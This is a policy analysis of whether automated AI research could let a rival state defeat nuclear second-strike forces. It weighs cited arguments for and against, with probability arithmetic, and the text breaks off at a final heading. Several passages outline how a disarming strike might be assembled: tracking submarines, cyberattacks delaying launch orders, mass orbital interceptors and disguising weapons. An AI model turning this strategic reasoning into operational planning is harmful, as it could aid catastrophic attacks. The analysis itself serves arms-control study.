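# Automated AI research in a rival state and the security of nuclear second-strike forces

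## Second-strike forces, strategic stability and structural risk

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat is weak if the attack would destroy the weapons needed to retaliate, so nuclear states hide some weapons at sea, keep others moving on land and put others in hardened silos. A state's second-strike forces are the nuclear weapons it expects to survive an attack and be available for retaliation.

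Some analysts argue that second-strike forces could be put at risk by automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing, training and improving AI systems. A state that had it might advance so quickly that it could defeat another state's second-strike forces. Other analysts expect the forces to survive. A third view is that a government's doubt about its forces is dangerous whether or not the doubt is justified. The threatened state could be any nuclear power, so "rival" may mean the United States to Beijing and China to Washington.

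### Why the ability to retaliate matters more than numbers

A state with 5,000 warheads at three airfields would have more reason to worry about a surprise attack than a state with 50 warheads on a submarine that nobody can find. One attack could destroy the larger arsenal and leave the smaller one untouched.

In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write that mutually assured destruction holds when each side recognises that both could inflict unacceptable damage in reply to a nuclear attack. They cite the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that the balance is stable only when neither side, "in striking first, can destroy the other's ability to strike back". Both conditions concern the ability to retaliate rather than the relative number of warheads.

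Britain comes close to the imaginary small state. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the yearly count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts its stockpile at 225 warheads and Russia's at 4,400. Only about 40 of the British warheads are at sea at any one time, all on a single submarine, and Britain would have to rely on those to retaliate after a surprise attack.

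Deterrence of this kind limits what states can do to each other without ending their conflicts. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot push Russia very far on matters it cares about enough to risk nuclear war. Nuclear-armed states can still fight below the nuclear threshold. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases with conventional weapons, and Kristensen and Korda report that analysts believe those bases have nuclear missions. Both governments took steps to keep the fighting conventional.

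A counterforce strike is an attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that direct them. It is disarming if too little survives for serious retaliation. A government can overestimate or underestimate its exposure to such a strike, so this report distinguishes second-strike forces from second-strike confidence, the government's belief that enough of its weapons would survive and reach their targets.

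### Crisis incentives and peacetime incentives

*Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) follows the nuclear-policy scholar James Acton in defining strategic stability as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to race to build them. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, in a 2025 SIPRI paper on military AI and nuclear escalation, say the term usually covers only first use. The wider definition is more useful here because the two incentives work on different timescales and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

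The crisis incentive works over hours or days. A government that expects an attack, and thinks its missiles would not survive one, has a reason to fire before it loses them. Its opponent can foresee this and so has a reason to fire earlier still, even if neither government wants a war. Missiles with several independently aimed warheads strengthen the incentive to fire first, because one of them may destroy the missiles in up to ten silos. Kristensen and Korda call this technology one of the most destabilising developments in nuclear strategy.

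Over years, states respond to the same insecurity by building new weapons and warning systems. Kristensen and Korda list several causes of nuclear modernisation, including ageing parts and corporate lobbying, and suggest that the most important may be every nuclear state's wish to keep a secure second strike as its adversaries improve their offensive and defensive weapons. China is the clearest current case. It has built three new fields of missile silos, and the US Department of Defense reported in 2025 that more than 100 of those silos held missiles. It is also building an early-warning system whose satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.

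Even if China built more silos purely for defense, they would give the United States a reason to deploy more warheads. They would also leave China with more missiles after an attack, which would reduce the pressure on Beijing to fire first in a crisis. Early warning protects missiles in silos without adding warheads to the stockpile, because it allows launch on warning, a policy of firing when sensors indicate an attack and before any warhead has landed. However, leaders would have to decide whether to fire within minutes, based on sensor data that may be wrong.

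### What the forces consist of

Ballistic-missile submarines carry long-range nuclear missiles and rely on staying hidden. The first states to build them argued that they add to stability because a surprise attack is unlikely to destroy them. Kristensen and Korda add, however, that a submarine close to another state's coast can hit targets there much sooner than a land-based intercontinental missile could, so submarines that one state deploys to deter an attack can look to the other like preparation for a first strike.

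Mobile launchers are large vehicles that carry and fire ballistic missiles. They survive by moving and by hiding under netting, under bridges and in tunnels. Russia and China have them, but the United States does not. Winter-Levy says this is because Americans would not have tolerated nuclear missiles on their roads.

Silos do not move, and satellites can photograph them. They are protected by concrete, by their number and by the option of launching their missiles on warning of an attack. Even empty silos help, because an attacker who cannot tell which silos are loaded has to aim at all of them. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China has 320 silo launchers for one type of missile and about 150 warheads for them.

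Bombers survive an attack by dispersing or by taking off in time. They are vulnerable on the ground, where Ukrainian drones damaged several Russian strategic bombers in 2025. Russia's fleet fell from about 67 aircraft to about 60, and during the year Russia spread many of its bombers across three other airbases.

The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces; the rest are in storage.

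| State | Warheads in stockpile | Of these, deployed | Ballistic-missile submarines | Land-based missile launchers | Nuclear-capable aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 13 | 324 (silo and mobile) | 60 bombers |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 14 | 400 (silo) | 65 bombers |
| China | 620 | 34 | 6 | 775 (silo and mobile) | 20 bombers |
| France | 290 | 280 | 4 | none | 50 |
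| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | 4 | none | none |
| India | 190 | 12 | 3 | 88 | 48 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | none | 126 | 36 |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | none | 50 | 50 |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | none in service | total unknown | none listed |

The Russian and American rows leave out launchers and aircraft for shorter-range weapons. China's 775 launchers include 300 for an intermediate-range missile that can also carry a conventional warhead, and only about a third of those 300 have a nuclear role. Israel has five other submarines that may carry nuclear cruise missiles.

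All of these figures are estimates, and they are getting harder to check. New START, the last treaty that required Russia and the United States to declare their long-range forces, expired in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces, 2026* (2026) gives the same totals, but Kristensen and Korda contribute to that count too, so it gives no further reason to trust them.

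A count of submarines also overstates what would survive a surprise attack, because a submarine in port is an easy target. Two of the 14 American submarines are usually in long-term maintenance and one or two more are often in shorter refits.

### Three ways to defeat retaliation

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who took part in the same 80,000 Hours interview, says an attacker has three options. It can destroy the weapons before their owner uses them. It can disable the nuclear command system, which consists of the sensors, people and communication links a government uses to decide on and order a launch. Or it can intercept the missiles after launch.

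For the first option, Horowitz and colleagues say the difficulty is finding submarines and mobile launchers and tracking them long enough for a weapon to arrive. Explosive power is rarely the obstacle. The attacker also has to hit every target at nearly the same time, since the first explosions would alert the remaining forces.

An attacker can combine the three methods, and their effects multiply. If ten of 100 warheads survive the strike, launch orders reach half of those, and interceptors stop half of the ones launched, two or three arrive. A missile defence that would be ineffective against 100 warheads might cope with five. A study that examines only one method can therefore make a second-strike force look safer than it is.

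### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose a state has n weapons and an attack destroys each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the attack destroys all of them is pⁿ, and the average number of survivors is n(1 − p).

If an attack has a 90% chance of sinking each of ten submarines, the chance of sinking all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and on average one survives. If an attack has a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers, the chance of destroying all of them is only about 0.6%, and on average five survive. The second attack is much less likely to destroy the entire force, even though it is more effective against each weapon.

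To be 99% sure of destroying all ten submarines, an attacker would need p, the probability of destroying each one, to be about 0.999. For 100 launchers, p would need to be about 0.9999. No commander could establish such figures by testing, because the attack can't be rehearsed on the real targets.

The number of surviving submarines an attacker could tolerate depends on how many warheads each one carries. Winter-Levy says that one submarine could carry as many as 200. Kristensen and Korda's figures imply that an American submarine normally carries fewer, between 80 and 100, on 20 missiles with four or five warheads each. With either load, destroying nearly all of the submarines would still be a poor result for the attacker.

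The formula is much less reassuring for a small force. With one submarine on patrol, n is 1 and the chance of losing everything at sea is p. Britain keeps one submarine on patrol, and late refits have made this harder to sustain. Its patrols lasted 60 to 70 days in the 1970s and now reportedly last 150 to 200. Also, n should count separate targets, which may be far fewer than the warheads. China keeps most of its warheads in storage sites, and one hit on a site could eliminate many of them.

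These calculations depend most on the assumption that the submarines' chances of survival are independent, which is also the assumption a technological surprise would be most likely to invalidate. Suppose all ten submarines give off the same faint signal, and a rival develops a way to detect it that has a 90% chance of working. There is then a 90% chance of losing all ten submarines and a 10% chance of losing none. The average number of survivors is still one, but the chance of a completely successful attack has risen from 35% to 90%.

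A milder version affects large forces too. Let q be the probability that the rival has found a weakness common to every launcher, and assume the risks to the launchers are otherwise independent. The chance of total loss becomes q + (1 − q)pⁿ. For the 100 launchers at p = 0.95, a q of 10% raises that chance from 0.6% to about 10.5%. Building another 100 launchers of the same kind lowers it only to 10%, because the new launchers would have the same weakness.

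Shared weaknesses are common in real nuclear forces. Every American and British ballistic-missile submarine carries the same type of missile, drawn from a common pool, and all six Chinese ones are thought to share a single type of their own. A shared command system is also a weakness, since crews that never receive an order cannot retaliate, however well they have hidden. These weaknesses are the best argument for keeping several different kinds of force, because a method that finds submarines is unlikely to find truck-mounted missiles.

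Correlation can also help the defender. If one sensor network guides the whole attack and a decoy fools it, the defender's entire force may survive. Under correlation, the attacker cannot count on a middling result, and a leader considering a disarming strike would have to accept some chance that it fails outright.

### Structural risk

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) uses the term "structural risk" for cases in which technology changes the incentives of several actors so that competent, well-meaning people make dangerous choices, even when no system malfunctions. The paper argues that the division often used in discussions of AI risk misses a great deal. That division covers only misuse, in which somebody uses a system to do harm, and accident, in which a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend.

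Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the trains ran as their builders intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also offer a rough test, which is whether better behaviour by one person could have greatly reduced the danger. It could have in cases of misuse or accident, but replacing that person does little to reduce a structural risk, because the danger comes mainly from the circumstances.

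Second-strike forces are Zwetsloot and Dafoe's leading example of AI changing incentives. Better collection and processing of data might let some states track missiles, submarines and command systems that were previously secure. States that feared this, even those with purely defensive aims, would feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. Any resulting war might be fought without AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the plausibility of this scenario remained to be seen.

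They also describe the reverse influence, of competition on technology. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Its sensors had detected her in time for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars. Competition, a structural pressure, had thus contributed to what looked like an accident. Horowitz and colleagues expect a similar pressure among nuclear states, because the more a government fears for its ability to retaliate, the more attractive risky automation may appear to it.

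The three categories therefore overlap in practice. A government that set out to disarm a rival and then blackmail it would be a clear case of intent, and calling it structural would add little. The structural category is more useful when one state pursues AI for commercial or defensive reasons and another cannot rule out an attempt to disarm it.

### The argument as a chain

The claim that automated AI research endangers second-strike forces has four steps.

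1. A state automates AI research, so that its AI systems improve with much less human labour.
2. It gains a capability gap, meaning that its AI is substantially better than a rival's at the same date.
3. It turns that advantage into military technology, such as better sensors, cyber weapons or interceptors, and fields it in useful numbers.
4. The technology endangers the rival's second-strike forces, or the rival's confidence in them.

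Automated research could widen the gap in capability between rival states even if the lag between them stays the same. A six-month lag matters little when the technology is improving slowly, but it may matter a great deal when the technology is improving fast. The second step is therefore easy to misread, because people often measure a lead only in months.

Each step can fail even if the ones before it hold. If each of the four steps had a 50% chance of holding if the earlier ones did, all four would hold about 6% of the time. That figure is only an illustration, but it shows how individually reasonable steps can lead to a conclusion that is improbable and still too serious to ignore. All four steps are disputed, from whether the leading state could keep its lead to whether any sensor could make the oceans transparent.

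Ordinary progress in sensors and data analysis already puts some pressure on second-strike forces, and Horowitz and colleagues discussed machine learning as an aid to finding launchers without assuming that AI would do its own research. States have usually had time to respond with quieter submarines, decoys and new hiding places. Automated research would differ if it produced military advances faster than a rival could respond, or several at once against submarines, launchers and command links. In the survival arithmetic, it would have to raise p before the rival could lower it again, or uncover a shared weakness that the rival did not know it had.

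The two halves of the fourth step also depend differently on the earlier steps. To defeat a rival's forces, a state has to complete every earlier step, with working weapons in the right places. The rival could lose confidence in its forces sooner. If its government learned of automated research in another country but could not see the results, it might begin to doubt its submarines while the second and third steps were still speculative.

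## The case that a rival's automated research could defeat second-strike forces

The case starts with automated AI research, one of six "tripwires" that Karnofsky (2024) proposes in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. A tripwire is a capability that should trigger costly safeguards once an AI system has it. A system crosses this one if it can do all the work of a leading company's main research teams at a similar cost, or if, by any means, it makes AI progress dramatically faster than in 2022–2024.

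Karnofsky's main worry is a feedback loop. He estimated in 2024 that each top research team had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers. AI that could do their work might be equivalent to hundreds of thousands more, all working on better AI. A country only a few months ahead could then soon have vastly more capable systems than anyone else, which he thinks could shift the balance of power in destabilising ways.

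He also treats skill at AI research as an early sign of research skill in other fields. He expects it to come first because developers want it most, experiments give quick results and little of the work has to be done in person. Those reasons also suggest a delay before other fields follow, since a new submarine sensor, for example, has to be tested at sea.

Karnofsky's section on AI research asks what would follow if research were automated, without claiming that this will happen by a certain date. He argues briefly that a large capability gap could follow, and calls the resulting risks "speculative and highly debatable". He lists military applications among the fields that might speed up, but he discusses only the balance of power and does not mention nuclear forces. Other writers argue that such a gap could lead to the defeat of a nuclear force.

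### From a capability gap to a disarmed rival

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects automated research to produce superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. He thinks billions of automated scientists and engineers could then fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, and that the state controlling them could probably destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent before the rival used it.

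He proposes a technology for each of the three ways to defeat retaliation. Better sensors and analysis would find mobile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip across the border, sabotage nuclear weapons and cut off the leadership. Robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile the rival could launch.

His main evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. By his figures, the American-led coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, and says that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a similar advantage, or that a few months might be enough if AI were improving fast enough.

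The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead can win a conventional war with few losses, but much weaker evidence about disarming a nuclear state. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition could miss some targets and still win. Aschenbrenner's other example, in which defences reportedly intercepted 99% of some 300 missiles that Iran fired at Israel, has the same problem. If Russia launched its 1,796 deployed warheads and a defence stopped 99% of them, about 18 would still arrive. Aschenbrenner expects future defences to do far better, though he grants that unknown scientific limits and other frictions could slow everything down. But he does not explain how a sensor would pick out a quiet submarine. He argues that military technology would advance rapidly, and largely assumes that the advances would include the inventions an attacker needs.

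*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) separates two kinds of advantage that Aschenbrenner treats as one. A state has "subnuclear dominance" if its AI lets it prevail in conflicts below the nuclear threshold while its rival can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. It has a "strategic monopoly" if it can also prevent that retaliation, for example through sensors that detect submerged submarines, systems that track mobile launchers, or effective missile defence. Only a strategic monopoly would free the United States from the limits that Russia's nuclear weapons now place on it.

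Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence to speed up every kind of military innovation, not just add one more weapon. This makes it hard to prepare for, because the defender does not know which of its forces will become vulnerable first. They expect threatened states to sabotage AI projects before any state gains a monopoly, and they call this regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The threatened state could be the United States. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes a case in which China is the first to get close to AI that can improve itself, and the United States considers cyberattacks on Chinese datacentres.

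Some opponents of an AI race accept much of this danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see three pathways by which AI could undermine nuclear deterrence:

- **Autonomous weapons.** Swarms of small drones could do great damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line. They might also destroy command posts and nuclear weapons very quickly.
- **Intelligence.** AI could make it much easier to locate warheads, missiles and submarines, which would make a preventive strike less risky for the attacker.
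- **Military decisions.** Commanders who rely on AI may have less time to think and may receive advice that favours escalation.

Autonomous weapons and better intelligence could defeat a second-strike force. Bad or hurried decisions could start a nuclear war even if every state's forces were perfectly safe, so they belong to a different argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that advanced AI could contribute directly, for instance by analysing intelligence, or by speeding up the science behind other military systems. Only the second contribution depends on AI doing research. Their agreement that the winner of the race could dominate everyone else adds little independent support, because they grant it for the sake of argument and question it later in the same paper.

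### The argument from speed

Nuclear deterrence has already outlasted several inventions that threatened it, including the thermonuclear bomb, the intercontinental missile and the missile with several independently aimed warheads. Anyone who argues that a rival's automated research could defeat second-strike forces needs to explain why AI would be different.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that deterrence survived earlier inventions mostly because they came slowly and each changed little enough by itself for rivals to adjust, though deterrence theory and luck also helped. The essay considers what might have happened if the United States had acquired a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarine at sea. It argues that Washington would have been sorely tempted to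 strike before Moscow could diversify its forces, and that Moscow would have been tempted to attack before Washington decided.

The author argues that automated military research could create such a mismatch by moving the leader years or decades ahead of its rivals. If a defender needs ten years to field a quieter submarine, a detection method that takes 20 years to go from laboratory to fleet poses little threat, provided the defender notices it in the first ten. A method that takes three years would leave the defender exposed for seven, even if the defender noticed it on the first day. Faster research might therefore make a detection method effective for a few years when the defender would otherwise have countered it before it was deployed.

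*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, gives a numerical example. If by 2030 AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster, the decade to 2040 would bring a century of progress at the old rate. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class ballistic-missile submarines. Before the last one first deployed, submarine detection would be 50 years beyond the level planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

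The factor of ten is a supposition, as Pruet and colleagues acknowledge. They say that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. Even a century of research would help the attacker find submarines only if there is something to discover, and it may be that no signal from a deep, quiet submarine carries far enough. The argument from speed makes a good case that deterrence has less protection than its history suggests, but it cannot show that a particular discovery is possible.

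Even a short period of vulnerability could matter. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, applies what the political scientist James Fearon called a commitment problem. A state about to acquire a disarming weapon might promise never to use it, and both states would be better off if its rival believed the promise. But the threat of retaliation makes such promises credible, and the weapon would remove that threat. The weaker state may therefore decide that it would do better to fight before the weapon is ready.

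Cotton-Barratt calls the result "fundamental instability", meaning that there is no peaceful arrangement that every side has an interest in keeping. He argues that automated science leads to faster military technology, and that it is dangerous if retaliation becomes infeasible. He gives the possibility that retaliation could become infeasible as one of his examples, but does not try to establish it.

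### What an attacker would have to do

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes the attack itself in far more detail. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, lists six requirements for a disarming strike, all of which he says the attacker must meet at the same time. He expects AI to ease three of them most: finding submarines, intercepting missiles and overcoming the nuclear taboo.

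| Requirement | Why it is hard | What Pimpale expects AI to change | Among the three eased most? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress launch on warning | The defender can fire before any warhead lands | AI finds software flaws that confuse or delay the warning system | No |
| Find and destroy submarines | The attacker must track them all in real time and sink them within minutes | Radar and laser satellites find them and underwater drones follow them | Yes |
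| Find and destroy mobile launchers | They rarely stay in view long enough to hit | The radar satellites that look for submarines also find launchers | No |
| Destroy all silos | Each needs almost a direct hit, and silos can launch fastest | Missiles become faster and more precise | No |
| Intercept surviving missiles | An interceptor costs far more than the missile it stops | Tens of thousands of interceptors wait in orbit | Yes |
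| Overcome the nuclear taboo | Leaders recoil from killing tens of millions of people | Precise, low-yield weapons cut the expected deaths to tens of thousands | Yes |

Pimpale argues that these requirements have been too expensive to meet, not physically impossible, and he expects automated design and engineering to lower the cost. He defends the prediction about cost at some length but gives less support for the claim about physics. The research he cites on submarine wakes found that satellites could detect them only under certain conditions, and the laser satellites he describes would need clear weather.

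The taboo fits awkwardly on the list. Greater precision might well make a strike easier to contemplate, but a leader could still refuse to be the first to use nuclear weapons since 1945, however few deaths were expected. Pimpale himself says in a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, that lower casualties do not affect whether the strike is technically feasible.

In his longer essay, Pimpale envisions an attack between 2032 and 2038, after AI has kept improving at about its recent pace and either the United States or China has moved significantly ahead. The leading systems automate most programming and routine office work and greatly speed up engineering, but they need not be superintelligent. This assumes far less than Aschenbrenner does. Pimpale estimates that a state could prepare a disarming strike within two to five years of gaining a sufficient lead.

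The most feasible version is a surprise attack in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, bombers sit at known airfields, and many submarines are in port. The attacker has to find the few submarines at sea and hit the other forces before they can launch. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while Pimpale thinks leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a reply. He considers this the part of the attack that depends least on AI.

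Pimpale's attacker wants about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, and preparing on that scale makes surprise harder to achieve. A rival that understood what the interceptors were for could hide its launchers and send more of its submarines to sea, removing much of the advantage of attacking in peacetime. Pimpale considers disguise, such as passing off an orbital bombardment system as a space datacentre, but admits that one successful spy could ruin the plan. He also considers building in the open, in the hope that the rival gives in without a fight. That would give the rival time to respond, and he concedes that preserving the ability to retaliate is usually easier than building a defence against it. He replies that better AI would let the attacker answer each countermeasure faster. His argument therefore depends on the size of the attacker's lead in AI, which he doesn't specify. He gives reasons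 why some country may pull ahead, including tighter secrecy and AI that helps to improve itself, but he assumes "a sufficient lead" in his scenario.

### How much must go right at once

If the attacker had an independent 90% chance of meeting each of Pimpale's six requirements, it would have about a 53% chance of meeting all six. To have a 90% chance of meeting all six, it would need a chance of more than 98% on each.

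Interception multiplies the effect of a strike, which that sum does not account for. If each of n warheads independently has a chance s of surviving the attack and being launched, and a chance m of then getting past the defences, the chance that none arrives is (1 − sm)ⁿ.

If a strike eliminated 99% of Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads and interceptors stopped 90% of the rest, 1.8 warheads would arrive on average, and the chance that none did would be about 17%. If the strike eliminated 99.9% and interceptors stopped 99% of the rest, that chance would rise to about 98%. Strike and defence together could therefore work in principle, but both would have to perform at a level no military has come near against a nuclear power. Pimpale notes that the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of success.

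Submarines worsen the attacker's odds, because warheads on the same submarine survive or sink together. If an attacker missed one American submarine carrying 90 warheads, and its defences had a 99% chance of stopping each warhead, it would have only about a 40% chance of stopping them all.

The attacker also needs enough warheads. In a 2006 study cited by Pimpale, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press counted 799 aim points for a strike on Russia and estimated that the United States would need 2,890 warheads to hit them. The United States now deploys 1,770, though Russia's forces have changed since the study and more accurate missiles might reduce the number needed.

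A supporter of the case could fairly object that the six requirements are not independent. Pimpale expects the leading state to pursue several huge military projects at once, all drawing on the same cheap research. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the state's AI is good enough. If it is, each requirement has a 99% chance of being met, and if it isn't, the whole attempt fails. The chance of meeting all six is then about 47%. If the six were independent and each had a 50% chance, it would be under 2%.

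Much of the disagreement about disarming strikes is over whether the steps they require would succeed or fail together or independently. A common research programme would certainly link the design problems. It would do less to link the other steps, because rockets still have to put satellites into orbit, shipyards have to build underwater drones, and a leader has to order the strike. Each of those could fail on its own, however good the AI was.

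Despite its argument from speed, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes only that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk. The author thinks a strike is unlikely to succeed by destroying the weapons alone, and finds a strike combined with missile defence more plausible. On whether the United States could overcome China's deterrent, the author's answer is "probably not", because China has its own AI industry. American doubts about a strike would give Beijing time to make its forces safer.

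Smaller nuclear powers look much more exposed because they have fewer warheads and less varied forces. Russia is unusual because it has a huge and diverse arsenal but almost no capacity to compete in AI. The author suggests that a leading state might not need to destroy that arsenal. It could outgrow Russia economically, build up overwhelming conventional forces and extract concessions one at a time, none of them worth a nuclear war. Russia would keep its second-strike forces but lose influence. This approach would be dangerous for the stronger state because it cannot know in advance which demand Moscow would fight over.

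## The case that second-strike forces will survive

Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy think AI will probably leave second-strike forces intact. They argue this in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "The end of mutual assured destruction?", and at greater length in an interview with 80,000 Hours. They expect AI to help an attacker find weapons and intercept missiles, but the attacker would have to get nearly everything right at once, on its first attempt, while the defender did all it could to interfere.

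80,000 Hours posted the interview in March 2026 under the title *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence (probably)*. Both guests hedge, as the "probably" suggests, and neither gives a percentage. Winter-Levy claims "a degree of confidence" that second-strike forces will survive, but he won't rule out periods in which they become vulnerable.

### Why better AI may not be enough

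Mobile launchers are the targets AI is best suited to finding. Satellites and other sensors probably collect more data than American analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so a system would have plenty of pictures from which to learn to recognise them. Winter-Levy accepts that this could shrink the area an attacker must search by orders of magnitude. However, the attacker must still follow every launcher deep inside hostile territory, and the defender can make that harder with netting and dummy vehicles, neither of which requires advanced AI. Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar and distorts sound, which leaves less data to analyse.

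AI could also help missile defences tell warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn the difference from examples controlled by the state that owns the missiles. Winter-Levy suggests that this state could alter its missile tests to mislead any system trained on them. It could also stop relying on missiles, as Russia is doing with Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel thousands of miles.

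Winter-Levy is least sure about nuclear command systems. Some bunkers are 700 metres underground, and a direct nuclear hit would probably not destroy them, so finding them gains the attacker little. But he calls cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten a command system, and says that exploitable flaws may already exist. An attack that only delayed the launch order might give the attacker enough time to destroy launchers and submarines.

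But he expects states to keep several separate networks running different software. Malware that sits in one of them for months may also be discovered, which could start the crisis the attacker wanted to avoid. Even a completely successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed, and the letter may order a nuclear response.

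### How certain an attacker would need to be

Lalwani asks what would happen if officials told the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. The president would have to believe a claim that nobody could fully check and fire hundreds, perhaps thousands, of nuclear weapons because of it.

The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that a disarming strike requires thousands of uncertain steps to go well, and he cannot see how even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate the chance of success without real-world tests.

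The attacker in the earlier example needed about a 99.9% chance of sinking each of ten submarines. To be 95% confident that a weapon works 99.9% of the time, engineers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

An attacker could rehearse parts of the operation, which weakens the argument somewhat. A navy can practise following a rival's submarines in peacetime. Winter-Levy says the US Navy was quite good at this between the 1960s and the 1980s, when Soviet submarines were noisier and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But the US Navy could not rehearse an attack on the whole Soviet force at once, or find out what the Soviet Union would do differently in a war.

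Strategists also disagree about how much certainty an attacker needs. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the other 10% would still devastate the United States. The rival view, damage limitation, has long been American policy. Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20, so they value being able to destroy most of an opponent's weapons even if some would survive.

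An attacker's need for near-certainty protects much better against a leader seeking advantage than against one who fears being attacked. If a strike destroyed 95% of Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads, about 90 would be left. The threat of retaliation with those 90 should deter any leader who could have peace instead. But a leader convinced that nuclear war was about to start anyway would be comparing 90 warheads with 1,796, and might attack. Fearon likewise thinks a premeditated strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will fire first.

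### What a stronger state still could not do

A state with much better AI might rely on its wealth and conventional forces instead of attempting a disarming strike. Winter-Levy argues that this would still not let it dictate terms to a nuclear rival, because disputes between nuclear states depend less on the balance of power than on a "balance of nerves". The side that cares more about the outcome will accept a greater risk of nuclear war. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength, but have had little success in coercing it on matters it considers vital.

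Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side usually wins. A nuclear crisis is more like an auction in which states bid by accepting risks of nuclear war. A state losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, and a government fighting for its survival has reason to bid higher than one fighting for influence.

Winter-Levy's other examples are less convincing. The United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite its superior technology, but neither opponent had nuclear weapons, so those wars are evidence about how hard occupation is, not about deterrence. He also points out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while only the United States had the bomb, but one government's choice is weak evidence of what another would do.

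Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, apply the same reasoning to the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They set out two possibilities:

- **AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact.** The winner of the race does not rule the world. It can win proxy wars more easily, because nuclear powers generally keep nuclear threats out of those. If the United States lost the race, it might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still deter an invasion of its own territory.
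- **AGI undermines nuclear deterrence.** Everyone is in danger, whoever wins. Threatened states take desperate measures to keep their ability to retaliate, such as giving more people the authority to launch, and if those measures fail, the fear of retaliation no longer keeps the peace.

Goldstein and Salib say that a country left with the only working nuclear arsenal could demand tribute or annex territory. A government that expected deterrence to fail would therefore still much prefer to win the race. Their argument against racing is strong mainly if deterrence is likely to hold, or if the dangers of the race outweigh the benefits of winning.

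Second-strike forces might survive for several reasons. A nuclear bomb needs no computer to explode, and missiles can work with technology that engineers of the 1950s would have understood. The weapons themselves are not connected to networks, so an attacker cannot hack them directly. American weapons are spread across submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. Submarines are also hard to detect by sound, because physics limits how much usable sound travels through churning seawater.

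Old, unconnected technology protects weapons well against hacking but doesn't make them harder to find. A truck carrying a simple missile is as visible as one carrying a sophisticated missile. Goldstein and Salib also describe the locations of American weapons as closely guarded secrets, which is true of submarines on patrol but not of silos.

They concede that Aschenbrenner "could be right" and that AI might be able to hack the systems that transmit launch orders. They think the most common mistake in discussions of AI is to underrate how much it could change, and the second most common is to assume that it could do anything. They end by asking for far more sophisticated analysis than their own.

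### AI as a tool for hiding

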